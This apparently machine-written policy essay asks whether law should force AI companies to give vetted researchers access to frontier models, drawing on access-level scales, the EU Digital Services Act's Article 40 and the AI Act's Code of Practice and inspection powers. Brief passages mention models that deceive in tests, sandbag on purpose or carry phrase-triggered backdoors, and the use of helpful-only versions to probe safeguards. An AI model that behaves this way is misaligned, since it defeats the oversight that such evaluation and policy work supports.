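# Should the law compel AI companies to give vetted researchers access to frontier models?

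## What researcher access means, and the first calls to guarantee it

Researcher access means that people outside an AI company can examine its models closely enough to check what the company reports about them. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because the companies that build them mostly keep them closed. Customers send text to a closed model over the internet and read its replies, while the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, stay on the company's servers. The company usually publishes a system card with a major release, which describes how it tested the model and what it found. Some outsiders run their own tests, often before release, but the company chooses these testers and sets the terms. Since 2023, researchers and policy groups have argued over whether the law should take that choice away from the companies.

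Suppose that a university researcher reads in a system card that a new model scored close to zero on a test of deceptive behaviour, and wants to run the test again. The researcher first needs the model snapshot, the fixed version on which the company ran the test. This can be hard to get. Companies withdraw old versions, and a model can change so much in its last weeks of development that outsiders test one version and the public gets another (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026). Companies also add filters to a model, which they can change at any time. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) gives the example of the image generators DALL-E and Gemini, whose makers used a filter that added words to users' prompts to make pictures of people more diverse.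 A researcher who did not know about the filter would attribute its effects to the model.

The researcher also needs the prompts and settings: the exact questions, the standing instructions that the company places before them (the system prompt), the amount of randomness in each answer, the number of attempts and the rule for grading. In a test of deception, the reasoning text that the model produces before its final answer may matter more than the answer itself. To learn why the model behaved as it did, the researcher may need to look at its internals. The researcher must also be free to publish, especially when the new score differs from the old one. If any of this is missing, a different score proves little, because the company can reply that the researcher tested something else.

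### Three kinds of outsider

A law could give access to a regulator's experts, evaluators the company chooses, or independent researchers with their own right to it. People on both sides of the debate often switch between these groups without saying so.

A regulator's experts examine a model to answer the authority's questions and report to the authority, which decides what to release to the public. Companies also choose outside evaluators, such as METR, which measures how much work AI systems can carry out unaided, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue goals of their own. Such groups often have deep expertise and may be quite willing to criticise, but their access depends on a contract with the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the public can rarely see the terms of these contracts and that the companies can substantially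 influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI mostly concerns evaluators chosen by the company.

Under a legal right of access, an independent researcher would apply to a public authority, which would check the applicant against legal criteria. Once vetted, the researcher would pursue a question they chose, and the company could refuse only on grounds the law allows. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already works roughly like this for data held by the largest online platforms.

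The researcher in the test case belongs to this last group. Requiring every company to hire outside evaluators would not help that researcher, and neither would giving a regulator the power to inspect. Similarly, concerns about opening models to hundreds of universities are not reasons to keep out a regulator's five experts. Government testing bodies are harder to classify. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the state, but it has tested models under voluntary agreements, so it is more like the evaluators a company admits than an inspector with a warrant.

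### How deep access can go

"Access" can mean anything from a chat window to the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues surveyed public evaluation reports, existing standards and the research literature, then drew up a scale of access levels. Each level combines three things they treat separately: access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the company discloses | Time |
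|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box, minimal information | Send inputs and read outputs, including reasoning text; use a helpful-only version; switch filters on and off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, an outline of the safeguards, assurances about its own test results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2: grey-box, substantial information | Also fine-tune the model, change how it picks each word, and see log-probabilities | Also its sampling settings and a detailed account of its test methods | At least 20 business days |
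| AL3: white-box, comprehensive information | Also read and alter internal activity, use gradients and inspect the filters directly | Also full internal reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

A helpful-only version of a model lacks the training or filters that make it refuse harmful requests. An evaluator at AL1 can use it to find out whether the model will produce working instructions for a cyberattack. If it does, that settles the question, but a failure to do so is much weaker evidence, because nobody can try every possible input. Weeks of testing could easily miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase sets off.

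AL2 adds fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that the evaluator supplies, and log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word. The evaluator can then test whether a little extra training brings out an ability that the model does not show when prompted, and can estimate the frequency of a rare answer without drawing thousands of samples. It remains hard to tell whether a model that fails a test is unable to pass it or is underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

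To help answer that question, AL3 gives evaluators activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input, and gradients, which show how changes to its parameters would affect its performance on a task. With these, an evaluator can look for internal signs of deception while the model gives an innocent answer. The evidence that such methods find what questioning misses comes from models with public weights. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator who had piloted white-box access on a closed model. Even AL3 cannot show whether a company would hold back a model that failed its tests, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine companies' decision-making and internal use of models as well as the models themselves.

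The test case fits none of the levels neatly. The researcher needs little more than AL1 access to rerun the deception test, but the sampling settings and the detailed account of the method come only with AL2, and the transcripts that would show how the company graded its own run come only with AL3. An ordinary paying customer has less than AL1 access, with the filters on and no helpful-only version. Charnock and colleagues say that replication requires stable access to the same model after newer ones have replaced it, partly so that developers cannot publish only their best runs, but none of the three levels includes such access. They designed the scale mainly for evaluations around a release, and a university researcher may well seek access a year later.

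### Leaks, theft and staff time

Companies have good reasons to be cautious. An evaluator who spends a month probing a model's safeguards will have a record of working ways around them. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a closed model's architecture, and access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct more. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan an attack. Even an honest evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to the next. Company staff also have to set up the access, monitor it and answer questions, often while preparing a release.

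Charnock and colleagues reply that safeguards can probably bring these risks under control. The main one is structured access, in which the evaluator works through an interface while the computation runs on the company's machines and the weights never leave. They would also add accounts that expire automatically, logs of who did what, non-disclosure agreements and, for the most sensitive documents, reading rooms on the company's premises. To save staff time, they suggest a single liaison at the company and common standards, so that each evaluation does not require a new negotiation.

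The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examined the risks in more detail. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, with support from Google. They rated combinations of access type and risk type as low, medium or high. They found the ability to alter a model's internals most dangerous, because an intruder could use it to remove safety controls or plant a backdoor. They gave the lowest ratings overall to querying a model and seeing evaluation data and results. Every type of access carried some risk, and stolen passwords or accounts left open after a project increased it. They recommend matching the protection to the type of access instead of restricting everything.

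Some of the danger is well documented. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues collect, this is the only one in which access granted to researchers led to a leak; the others involve employees, contractors, customers and criminals. Meta had handed over the weights themselves, which structured access avoids. There is also direct evidence that companies can manage fairly deep access when they want to. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown British and American government testers several versions of their safeguards, along with design details and known weaknesses. This tells us less about a scheme open to many universities, because it involved only a few trusted bodies.

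The rest is largely analogy. The reading rooms, escorts and staff screening come from other industries. The precedents that Charnock and colleagues cite are mostly regulators' practices, such as inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration, so they support access for a regulator's experts better than access for academics. The liaison and the common standards are also sensible borrowings, but nobody has measured their effect on an AI company's workload. Some of the technical tools are still clumsy. Secure enclaves, for example, let two parties compute together without exposing their secrets, but they require everyone to be online at once. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and ask for data from real evaluations to test them. Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks because companies already submit to outside assessments that no law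 requires. This is weak support for a mandate, since a company that volunteers can choose the access that burdens it least.

The objection is weaker than it first appears for a researcher who wants to repeat a published test. That researcher needs to query the model and see how the company evaluated it, the two types of access that Hurel and colleagues rate lowest overall. The exception is a test with hazardous contents. Transcripts from a biological weapons evaluation may name particular pathogens, so a company could reasonably insist on a secure room or refuse to hand over the prompts.

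### The early campaigns, 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford published the first detailed study of what researchers need, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* by Bucknall and Trager. They reviewed published safety research to see which forms of access it had relied on, and interviewed AI researchers. They found that researchers dropped projects because they lacked a suitable model. One interviewee wanted to study how models keep track of which value belongs to which variable, but the best open models could not do this reliably, and the researcher lacked sufficient access to the closed models that could. Evaluations suffered less, because most required only asking a model questions and reading its answers.

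Bucknall and Trager asked companies to build "research APIs", interfaces that would let outside researchers fine-tune models, see the scores behind each word choice, compare related models of different sizes, and know which model they were using. Companies would also keep old versions available after new ones came out, so that others could reproduce the results. Bucknall and Trager left out access to internals, which they considered too sensitive while the methods for studying them were immature. More trusted researchers would get more access, and a board independent of the company's own research could assess each project. GovAI made a similar case to the US government. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the federal telecommunications agency NTIA, quotes GovAI's view that a "research API should have different access tiers based on trust".

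Companies were asked to do all this but had no legal duty to, and they have done part of it. By January 2026 companies had at various times offered fine-tuning, sampling controls and log-probabilities, and Charnock and colleagues judged AL2 "clearly within reach". But evaluators still had less than a week with some new models. The embedded evaluations of late 2026 give outsiders much deeper access, similar to an employee's and over a long period, but only a handful of organisations have it.

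The next campaign was about companies' terms of service, which forbid users to produce harmful content. A safety test often consists of trying to do just that, so a careful researcher can look the same to the company as a criminal. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, with an open letter in support. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, Longpre's team found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts used for public-interest research. In one case, researchers were checking whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material, and the company closed several of their paid accounts without a refund.

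The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act added to the worry, because it makes exceeding one's authorised access to a computer a crime and lets companies sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Act, ruling that a person entitled to use a database does not violate the Act merely by using the database for an improper purpose. A researcher who provokes forbidden output through an ordinary account has therefore probably only broken a contract. But no court had settled the point for AI, and NTIA observed that the ruling had not fully dispelled researchers' fears.

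Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour with two parts, which companies would adopt voluntarily. In the legal part, companies would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. The technical part dealt with account suspensions. Researchers could register their plans in advance so that staff could check flagged accounts against them, and those wrongly suspended would have a proper appeal. Universities or other bodies might also give their own researchers access and answer for misuse. The idea has since gained support as a task for governments too. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues asked both policymakers and developers for targeted safe harbours, on condition that auditors follow established best practices, which suggests that protection was still incomplete. A safe harbour also only protects people who already have access. It would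 stop a company from punishing the researcher in the test case, but would not oblige it to keep the snapshot running.

Harrington and Vermeulen published the broadest early survey of company practice in August 2024, with support from the Mozilla Foundation. They used desk research and interviews to examine OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered an explicit safe harbour, which covered security research but did not clearly protect safety testing. Google offered stable versions of Gemini and published the date it would withdraw each one. This was good practice for the time, but studies could not be replicated on a version after its withdrawal. Most of the six companies did not offer enough transparency or stability for reproducible research.

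Their larger complaint was that the companies acted as gatekeepers. A company that asks for a research plan can turn down projects that threaten its business without disclosing that reason. The choice of researchers can be skewed even without bad intent. OpenAI acknowledged that the outsiders who tested GPT-4 before release leaned towards English-speaking academics in the United States, Canada and Britain.

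Seven of the survey's eight recommendations were for companies. The eighth was for policymakers to create an independent body that would select researchers and arrange their access. The body could be voluntary, but Harrington and Vermeulen thought a legal mandate might be needed to secure access for both government institutes and authorised researchers, and took Article 40 as a model. Their main reason was that leading companies had agreed in 2023 to let the British institute test models before release, but by April 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all released new models without doing so.

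That argument has since weakened. The institute had assessed 30 models by the end of 2025, which suggests that voluntary cooperation can work for a well-funded state body. This is weak evidence that it can work for university researchers, who lack that standing. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues still described decisions on outside access as ad hoc, with no shared international standard.

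## The precedent from platform law: Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, 2022 to 2026

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services that entered into force in November 2022, gives researchers a right to data held by the largest platforms, so the companies no longer decide whether to grant access. When Harrington and Vermeulen proposed Article 40 as a model for AI in 2024, researchers could not yet use its most ambitious part. They have been applying under that part since October 2025. In August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the Act's strictest tier, to which Article 40 applies.

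### Who must share, and what

The duty applies to online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission designates each service by name and has listed about 25, including Facebook, TikTok, Temu and Google Search. Their owners must assess the "systemic risks" they pose, which the Act sorts into four groups: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, civic debate and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's well-being. Researchers may use Article 40 only to study these risks in the EU or to check how well companies' measures against them work.

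The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out two routes to data. One, under Article 40(12), covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. The researcher applies directly to the company and does not need a university post, but must be independent of commercial interests, disclose funding, protect the data and request only what the research requires. The company must give access without undue delay and should supply real-time data where technically possible.

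Article 40(4) covers data the public cannot see, and a public authority vets the researchers who request it. The details are in a delegated act, a set of rules that the European Commission adopts to fill in a law. This act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025), took effect on 29 October 2025. Its examples of data that researchers can request include what individual users saw, how a service personalises recommendations, logs of changes to moderation systems, and the results of tests that a company runs on new features before launching them. Those pre-launch tests are the closest thing in platform law to the tests in a system card. Researchers outside the EU can also apply if they study risks inside it.

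### One application, step by step

On the day the portal opened, two computer scientists and a lawyer at two Dutch universities filed one of the first applications. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election, according to *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026). They asked for public posts that they could not collect reliably through TikTok's own research interface, and for non-public material such as the posts that users had reported and the internal guidelines for moderators.

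Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, which supervises online services. Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country, as the Dutch team did, or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. The researchers' home coordinator only gives an opinion, and the coordinator where the platform is based decides. For TikTok and most other large platforms, that is the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

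Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists the seven criteria of Article 40(8). Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the project. They must be able to keep the data secure and confidential, and must justify which data they want and for how long. Their research must serve the purposes the Act allows, and they must commit to publishing the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

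The coordinator has 80 working days to decide, or longer if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request", which fixes the start date, end date and conditions of access. The company may suggest conditions, but the coordinator sets them. It can have the data sent to the researchers, or require them to work in a secure environment that the data never leaves. The company must supply the documentation needed to understand the data. It may not hinder the research by adding its own rules about storage or standard analytical tools.

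A company can ask the coordinator to amend the request on two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that access would create a significant vulnerability in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. On the second ground, the coordinator weighs how likely and how severe the harm is, and whether the access conditions already prevent it. Commercial interests do not automatically justify a refusal, though they can justify tighter conditions. A company that still disagrees can request mediation at its own expense, though the coordinator can decline, and either side can go to court.

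The process can take 145 working days, or nearly seven months: 80 for the coordinator, five for the company to request mediation, 20 to appoint a mediator and 40 for the mediation itself. This doesn't include the time spent on the amendment request.

The Dutch team never reached that stage. In February 2026 the Irish coordinator rejected their application on five of the seven criteria. They had failed to prove that they were university researchers, because they sent documents in a language the coordinator does not accept. The coordinator also found too little information on their independence, their data security, their need for the data and the time frame, and how they would publish without exposing personal data. Yet their data plans met the standard that had won them research grants, and two of them had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work. They had applied before the coordinator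 published its guidance.

Goanta and Iamnitchi now describe Article 40 as a legal procedure with an "incredibly high burden of proof". They say a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff should take part from the start. They still think strict checks are right for such sensitive data. But a scheme that demands this much work favours large universities that can spare the staff.

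### The first year of requests

By 19 May 2026 the coordinators had received 49 applications, mostly for data from social media platforms (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Some concerned AI features. The Commission and the coordinators met the companies that day to prepare for the first reasoned requests. A Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access, but that national regulators were getting closer to granting it after a difficult start (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

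Four months later, in mid-September, coordinators had still not approved a single application for non-public data and were taking researchers through several rounds of questions, according to Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Her account comes from a conference talk that Bruns (2026) took notes on in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. The Commission's May figures do not list refusals separately, so the Dutch case cannot show how common they are.

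Some of the delay is probably normal for a new scheme. The Irish guidance appeared only in February 2026, and one national authority handles most of the work. But without an approved application, nobody can know whether companies would hand over internal data on request or fight every case.

Researchers have more experience with access to public data, and it has been mixed. In the first year they met inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, an academic guide to both routes. In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the Act, €120 million against X. It fined X for failing to give researchers access to public data, for the deceptive design of its blue checkmark and for its opaque register of advertisements, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On*. The Commission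 has also issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over public data, and accepted binding promises from the shopping platform AliExpress. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which gives companies reason to take the duty seriously, but the case against X took two years.

Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, got a faster answer by going to court. It wanted X's public data to study the Hungarian election of 12 April 2026. X refused, and a Berlin court ruled that it lacked jurisdiction because X has its EU base in Ireland. On 17 February, two months after the group first went to court and eight weeks before the vote, the Berlin Court of Appeal overturned that decision and ordered X to open its data interface to the group. The order ran until 30 June and removed the usual limits on the amount of data (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How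 Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*).

The ruling suggests that a right researchers can enforce themselves may be more useful to them than a regulator's power to impose fines. However, it is a German ruling about public data. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can enforce the Act against the largest platforms alongside the Commission.

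### From stored data to a working model

Article 40's process for choosing researchers is the part that would transfer most easily to AI. A public authority applies published criteria, and a company must justify any objection on limited grounds. This would answer Harrington and Vermeulen's complaint about gatekeeping. The criteria would also exclude researchers with a commercial stake in the result, possibly including some evaluators paid by AI companies.

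Tying access to a public purpose would work in an AI law too, but the law would need its own list of risks, because the Act's list was written for social media, online shops and search engines. A study of whether a chatbot misleads voters fits that list well, but a test of whether a model deceives its developers, or could help someone build a biological weapon, would fit only awkwardly, under "public security".

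According to Bruns's account of Weller's talk, platforms opposed Article 40 by saying that their data were too sensitive and that researchers would handle them negligently, although the platforms regularly sold such data to paying customers. AI companies could easily make the same argument. A company that sells the public access to a model can hardly call the same queries dangerous when a vetted researcher sends them. But this reply fails for helpful-only versions and access to a model's internals, which ordinary customers cannot buy.

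The delegated act's safeguards are a poor fit for these cases. They are largely personal logins, access records and secure environments, which stop people from copying data or seeing more than they should. With a helpful-only model, the dangerous material may be in the answers, which the researcher has to read to do the work. A secure environment can keep the weights from leaving, but a researcher who has read instructions for a weapon could still remember them afterward. An authority that granted such access would have to judge whether the experiment itself was safe, and none of the seven criteria directly covers that.

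A more basic difficulty is that Article 40 covers data the company holds. A platform can meet a request by handing over records or letting researchers see them. Rerunning a test on a model produces new records, and somebody has to keep the right version of the model working. None of the Commission's examples of data resembles a working model, although one could argue that a model counts, since neither the Act nor the delegated act defines the word, as Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier*. Annabell also finds that platforms already read "data" narrowly, as predefined sets of aggregated and anonymised numbers. An Article 40 for AI would have to name what it covers, including snapshots, sampling settings and test transcripts, or AI companies would have good reason to read it narrowly too.

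Running a model also costs far more than keeping stored records, because the model occupies expensive chips whenever it runs. The delegated act contains a small precedent. It requires the operator of a secure environment, which can be the platform or a third party, to ensure that researchers have enough computing power for their project. The rules do not specify who pays. The cost of a single replication may be modest, since a customer could send the same number of prompts for an ordinary fee. Keeping every retired snapshot available for years would cost much more, and an AI law would probably need a time limit or a rule for sharing the cost.

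Published findings about AI models may be easier to check than findings about platform data. Goanta and Iamnitchi worry that contracts will confine the most sensitive platform data to the research team, so that reviewers cannot check the results. If a snapshot of a model stays available, a second vetted team can rerun the test without seeing the first team's files. That only helps if vetting is quick, because a company could easily withdraw the version a researcher wants to test before a seven-month procedure ends.

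### ChatGPT under the Act

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI, its owner, has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT was classed as a search engine because it can search the web and the Act has no category for AI services. Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

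Many conversations with ChatGPT involve no search, and it is not settled whether the Act's stricter duties cover them. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, offer two arguments for a broad reading. The first is that OpenAI must assess risks from its service and its "related systems", which may include the chat function. The second is that, even if chat is not a related system, the design of the underlying model affects which sources the search function selects, how it ranks them and how reliable its answers are. The second argument is safer because it does not depend on how the Commission classifies chat, but it supports covering only the model's role in search.

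Either way, vetted researchers will be able to ask for internal data on the risks that ChatGPT's search function poses to elections, minors or mental health, and on what OpenAI does about them. The route for public data will also apply. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, has already tried to use Article 40 to study another AI product, Google's AI Overviews. These generated summaries appear above ordinary search results and fall under the Act because they are part of Google Search. In October 2025, AlgorithmWatch applied for figures on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the summary. The request concerns what users do, so Google could answer it in full without giving AlgorithmWatch access to the model.

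If the system card in the test case came from OpenAI, the researcher could apply from January 2027, but would have to link deceptive behaviour to a risk on the Act's list and persuade the coordinator that the tested model belongs to the search service or a related system. If the application succeeded, the researcher would at best get OpenAI's own records of the test (the prompts, settings and transcripts), which Charnock and colleagues place at their deepest level of access. The researcher could then regrade the answers to check the published score. OpenAI could ask for changes to protect trade secrets, which might mean the researcher has to read the transcripts in a secure environment. Article 40 would not clearly oblige OpenAI to run the old snapshot again, or even to keep it. If the system card came from a company with no designated service, the researcher could not apply.

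## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice: from external evaluators to enforceable access, 2025 to 2026

The Digital Services Act applies to an AI model only through a service that uses it. The EU's AI Act regulates the models themselves, and since August 2025 it has put extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". Here the term means the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models, not the four groups of risk in the Digital Services Act. Under Article 55, these companies must evaluate their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Article 55 doesn't specify who runs the tests, and Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, allows for internal or independent external testing.

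The Code of Practice of July 2025 goes further, but only for companies that sign it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed, so it must show by other means that it meets Article 55. The Commission has told companies outside the Code to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Signatories get no immunity, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Breaking a commitment in the Code does not automatically break the law either, so to fine a signatory for shutting out evaluators, the Commission would have to show that the company had breached the Act itself.

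### Outside evaluators before release: Appendix 3.5

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out two commitments on outside access in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. They apply at different times and entitle evaluators to different things, though people often treat them as one.

Appendix 3.5 concerns the full risk assessment a company completes before releasing a model. The company repeats it after major changes and, for its most capable models, usually every six months. The assessment must always cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must have its own team test the model for these risks and must also appoint qualified outsiders to test it.

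These evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. They must be independent of the company in their finances, operations and management. The company must give them adequate access, information, time, computing power and engineering support. This can include the model's activations and gradients, its reasoning text, a helpful-only version, the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results. The company needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyse what they send and receive.

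The Code already provides for white-box access on paper, but what evaluators get depends largely on the words "adequate", which the Code leaves undefined, and "as appropriate", which qualifies the deeper forms of access. The company is the first to judge what a test needs, and it may weigh the risk to the model's security. The Code is more specific about time, giving at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods. That would be a clear improvement for evaluators who have had less than a week with a new model.

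A company can skip outside testing for a particular risk if it considers the new model "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. It must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, and it must know of no other difference that could materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The exemption makes sense for a small update or a cheaper variant, and a much more capable model should fail the benchmark condition. But a company may use a model released before the Code as its reference if it has no reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable, so a chain of exemptions could start from a model that no outsider ever tested.

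The other exemption applies when a company searches for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The search must start early. The Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days, which are separate from the 20 days of testing. The company may then go ahead without an external evaluator, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption could apply quite often because, according to Christoph, few people are qualified to assess frontier models.

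The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The company must give any available reports to the AI Office, within the limits of confidentiality, and explain its choice of evaluator or why it had none. Companies need only publish a summary of their risk report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Access after release: Measure 3.5

Measure 3.5 applies from when a model goes on the market until the company retires it. The company must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators adequate free access to the most capable version on the market with regard to the risk in question, its chains-of-thought (its reasoning text) and the matching version with the fewest safeguards (the helpful-only version, if one exists). The company can provide access through an online interface, on its premises, on hardware it supplies or by releasing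 the weights. The exemption for similarly safe models also applies to this measure.

Measure 3.5 requires companies to publish criteria for assessing applications, which makes it closer to a research programme than Appendix 3.5 is. The Code's definition of an independent external evaluator also includes individuals, whereas Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires applicants to belong to a research organisation. However, the company writes the criteria, decides how many evaluators are enough and chooses them. No public authority vets the applicants or overrules a refusal.

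The Code also adopts much of the 2024 campaign's proposal for a safe harbour. A company may not take legal or technical action against these evaluators in retaliation for their testing or publications. An evaluator loses this protection by deliberately disrupting the service, misusing personal data, endangering the public or using findings as a threat. Evaluators must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure may not let the company delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when publishing the findings would materially increase the risk.

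This is stronger than the voluntary promises Longpre's team asked for, because signatories rely on the Code to show a regulator that they comply with the law. It protects the evaluators a company admits under Measure 3.5, but doesn't clearly protect a researcher who runs the same tests through an ordinary paid account.

### The dispute over the drafts

Companies objected to these provisions while experts were drafting the Code. On 10 February 2025, Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the economy ministry in Berlin its criticisms of the second draft. The sender and date come from the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2026). In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, Microsoft opposed a duty to give evaluators, on request, "non-restrictive"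 access and enough time, engineering support and computing power. It argued that these terms "go far beyond the still-evolving norms", by which companies admit selected assessors under strict security and confidentiality rules. For released models, Microsoft preferred options such as external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws.

In its April 2025 comments, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft now asked that the Code encourage outside assessment instead of requiring it. Citing Recital 114, it argued that the Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing. It also objected that few outsiders could assess models' risks and that nobody had yet developed sound criteria for judging their tests. In Microsoft's view, the Code should encourage outside assessment before release only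 if a model posed additional risks compared with existing models and the company lacked its own expertise but could find qualified assessors. An unsigned paper on the second draft, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, added that compulsory third-party assessments could expose intellectual property and cause delays.

Defenders of a strict Code mostly criticized the companies' influence. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* described a process led by 13 scientists, with more than 1,000 participants. It accused the Commission of giving a few large US companies privileged access through bilateral meetings near the end of the process, and argued that their lobbying for a weaker Code contradicted their claims to act in the public interest. The complaint about who writes the rules is serious, but it does not address Microsoft's point about the shortage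 of evaluators.

Microsoft was right that the Act does not order companies to bring in outside evaluators. Its appeal to existing norms was weaker, since a code meant to improve practice will ask for more than companies already do. The final Code kept external assessment as a commitment, but it exempts models that are no riskier than existing ones and companies that cannot find an evaluator. These exemptions are close to two of Microsoft's three conditions. The Code does not exempt a signatory for having experts on its own staff.

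The signatories' actions since then are much harder to determine. By early December 2026 there was no public evidence that any of them had published selection criteria under Measure 3.5, named an evaluator admitted under it or given anyone a version with fewer safeguards on that basis. Before its enforcement powers took effect in August, the European Commission stated in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant companies had signed the Code and were implementing it, but it gave no details about outside access. Companies do work with METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators. Those contracts may satisfy Appendix 3.5, but they do not show that anyone else can apply. Companies report to the AI Office in confidence, so some compliance may not be visible, but this cannot explain the lack of selection criteria, which are supposed to be public.

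### The Commission's power to inspect

Article 92 of the Act applies whether or not a company has signed the Code. The Commission can itself evaluate a model if the information the company has supplied is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It can demand access to the model for these evaluations.

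The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the details. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. It can demand every level of access that the company's employees have, or more. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the company may not impose constraints that materially impede it. The Commission can also order the company to switch off logging where this is necessary to protect the evaluation, which stops the company from tracking the inspectors' questions and preparing for them next time.

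The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether they have had contracts with the company concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. If they did, the rule could exclude many of the most experienced evaluators, who test models under contract. The company may raise concerns about an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain suitable security throughout their appointment.

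An evaluation under Article 92 is an inspection, even when academics carry it out. The Commission chooses the model, the question and the experts, who work on its behalf. The experts gain no right to publish what they find, and outsiders cannot apply to study a question of their own, whereas Article 40 of the Digital Services Act allows researchers to do so. Still, Article 92 shows that EU lawmakers consider very deep access to a closed model workable, at least for a few people bound by strict secrecy.

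A company that refuses to give the Commission access to a model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 of the Act sets the same ceiling for every offence it lists. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. A lower ceiling could tempt a company to refuse access if it expected the inspection to uncover a breach that carried a larger fine.

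### Enforcement since August 2026

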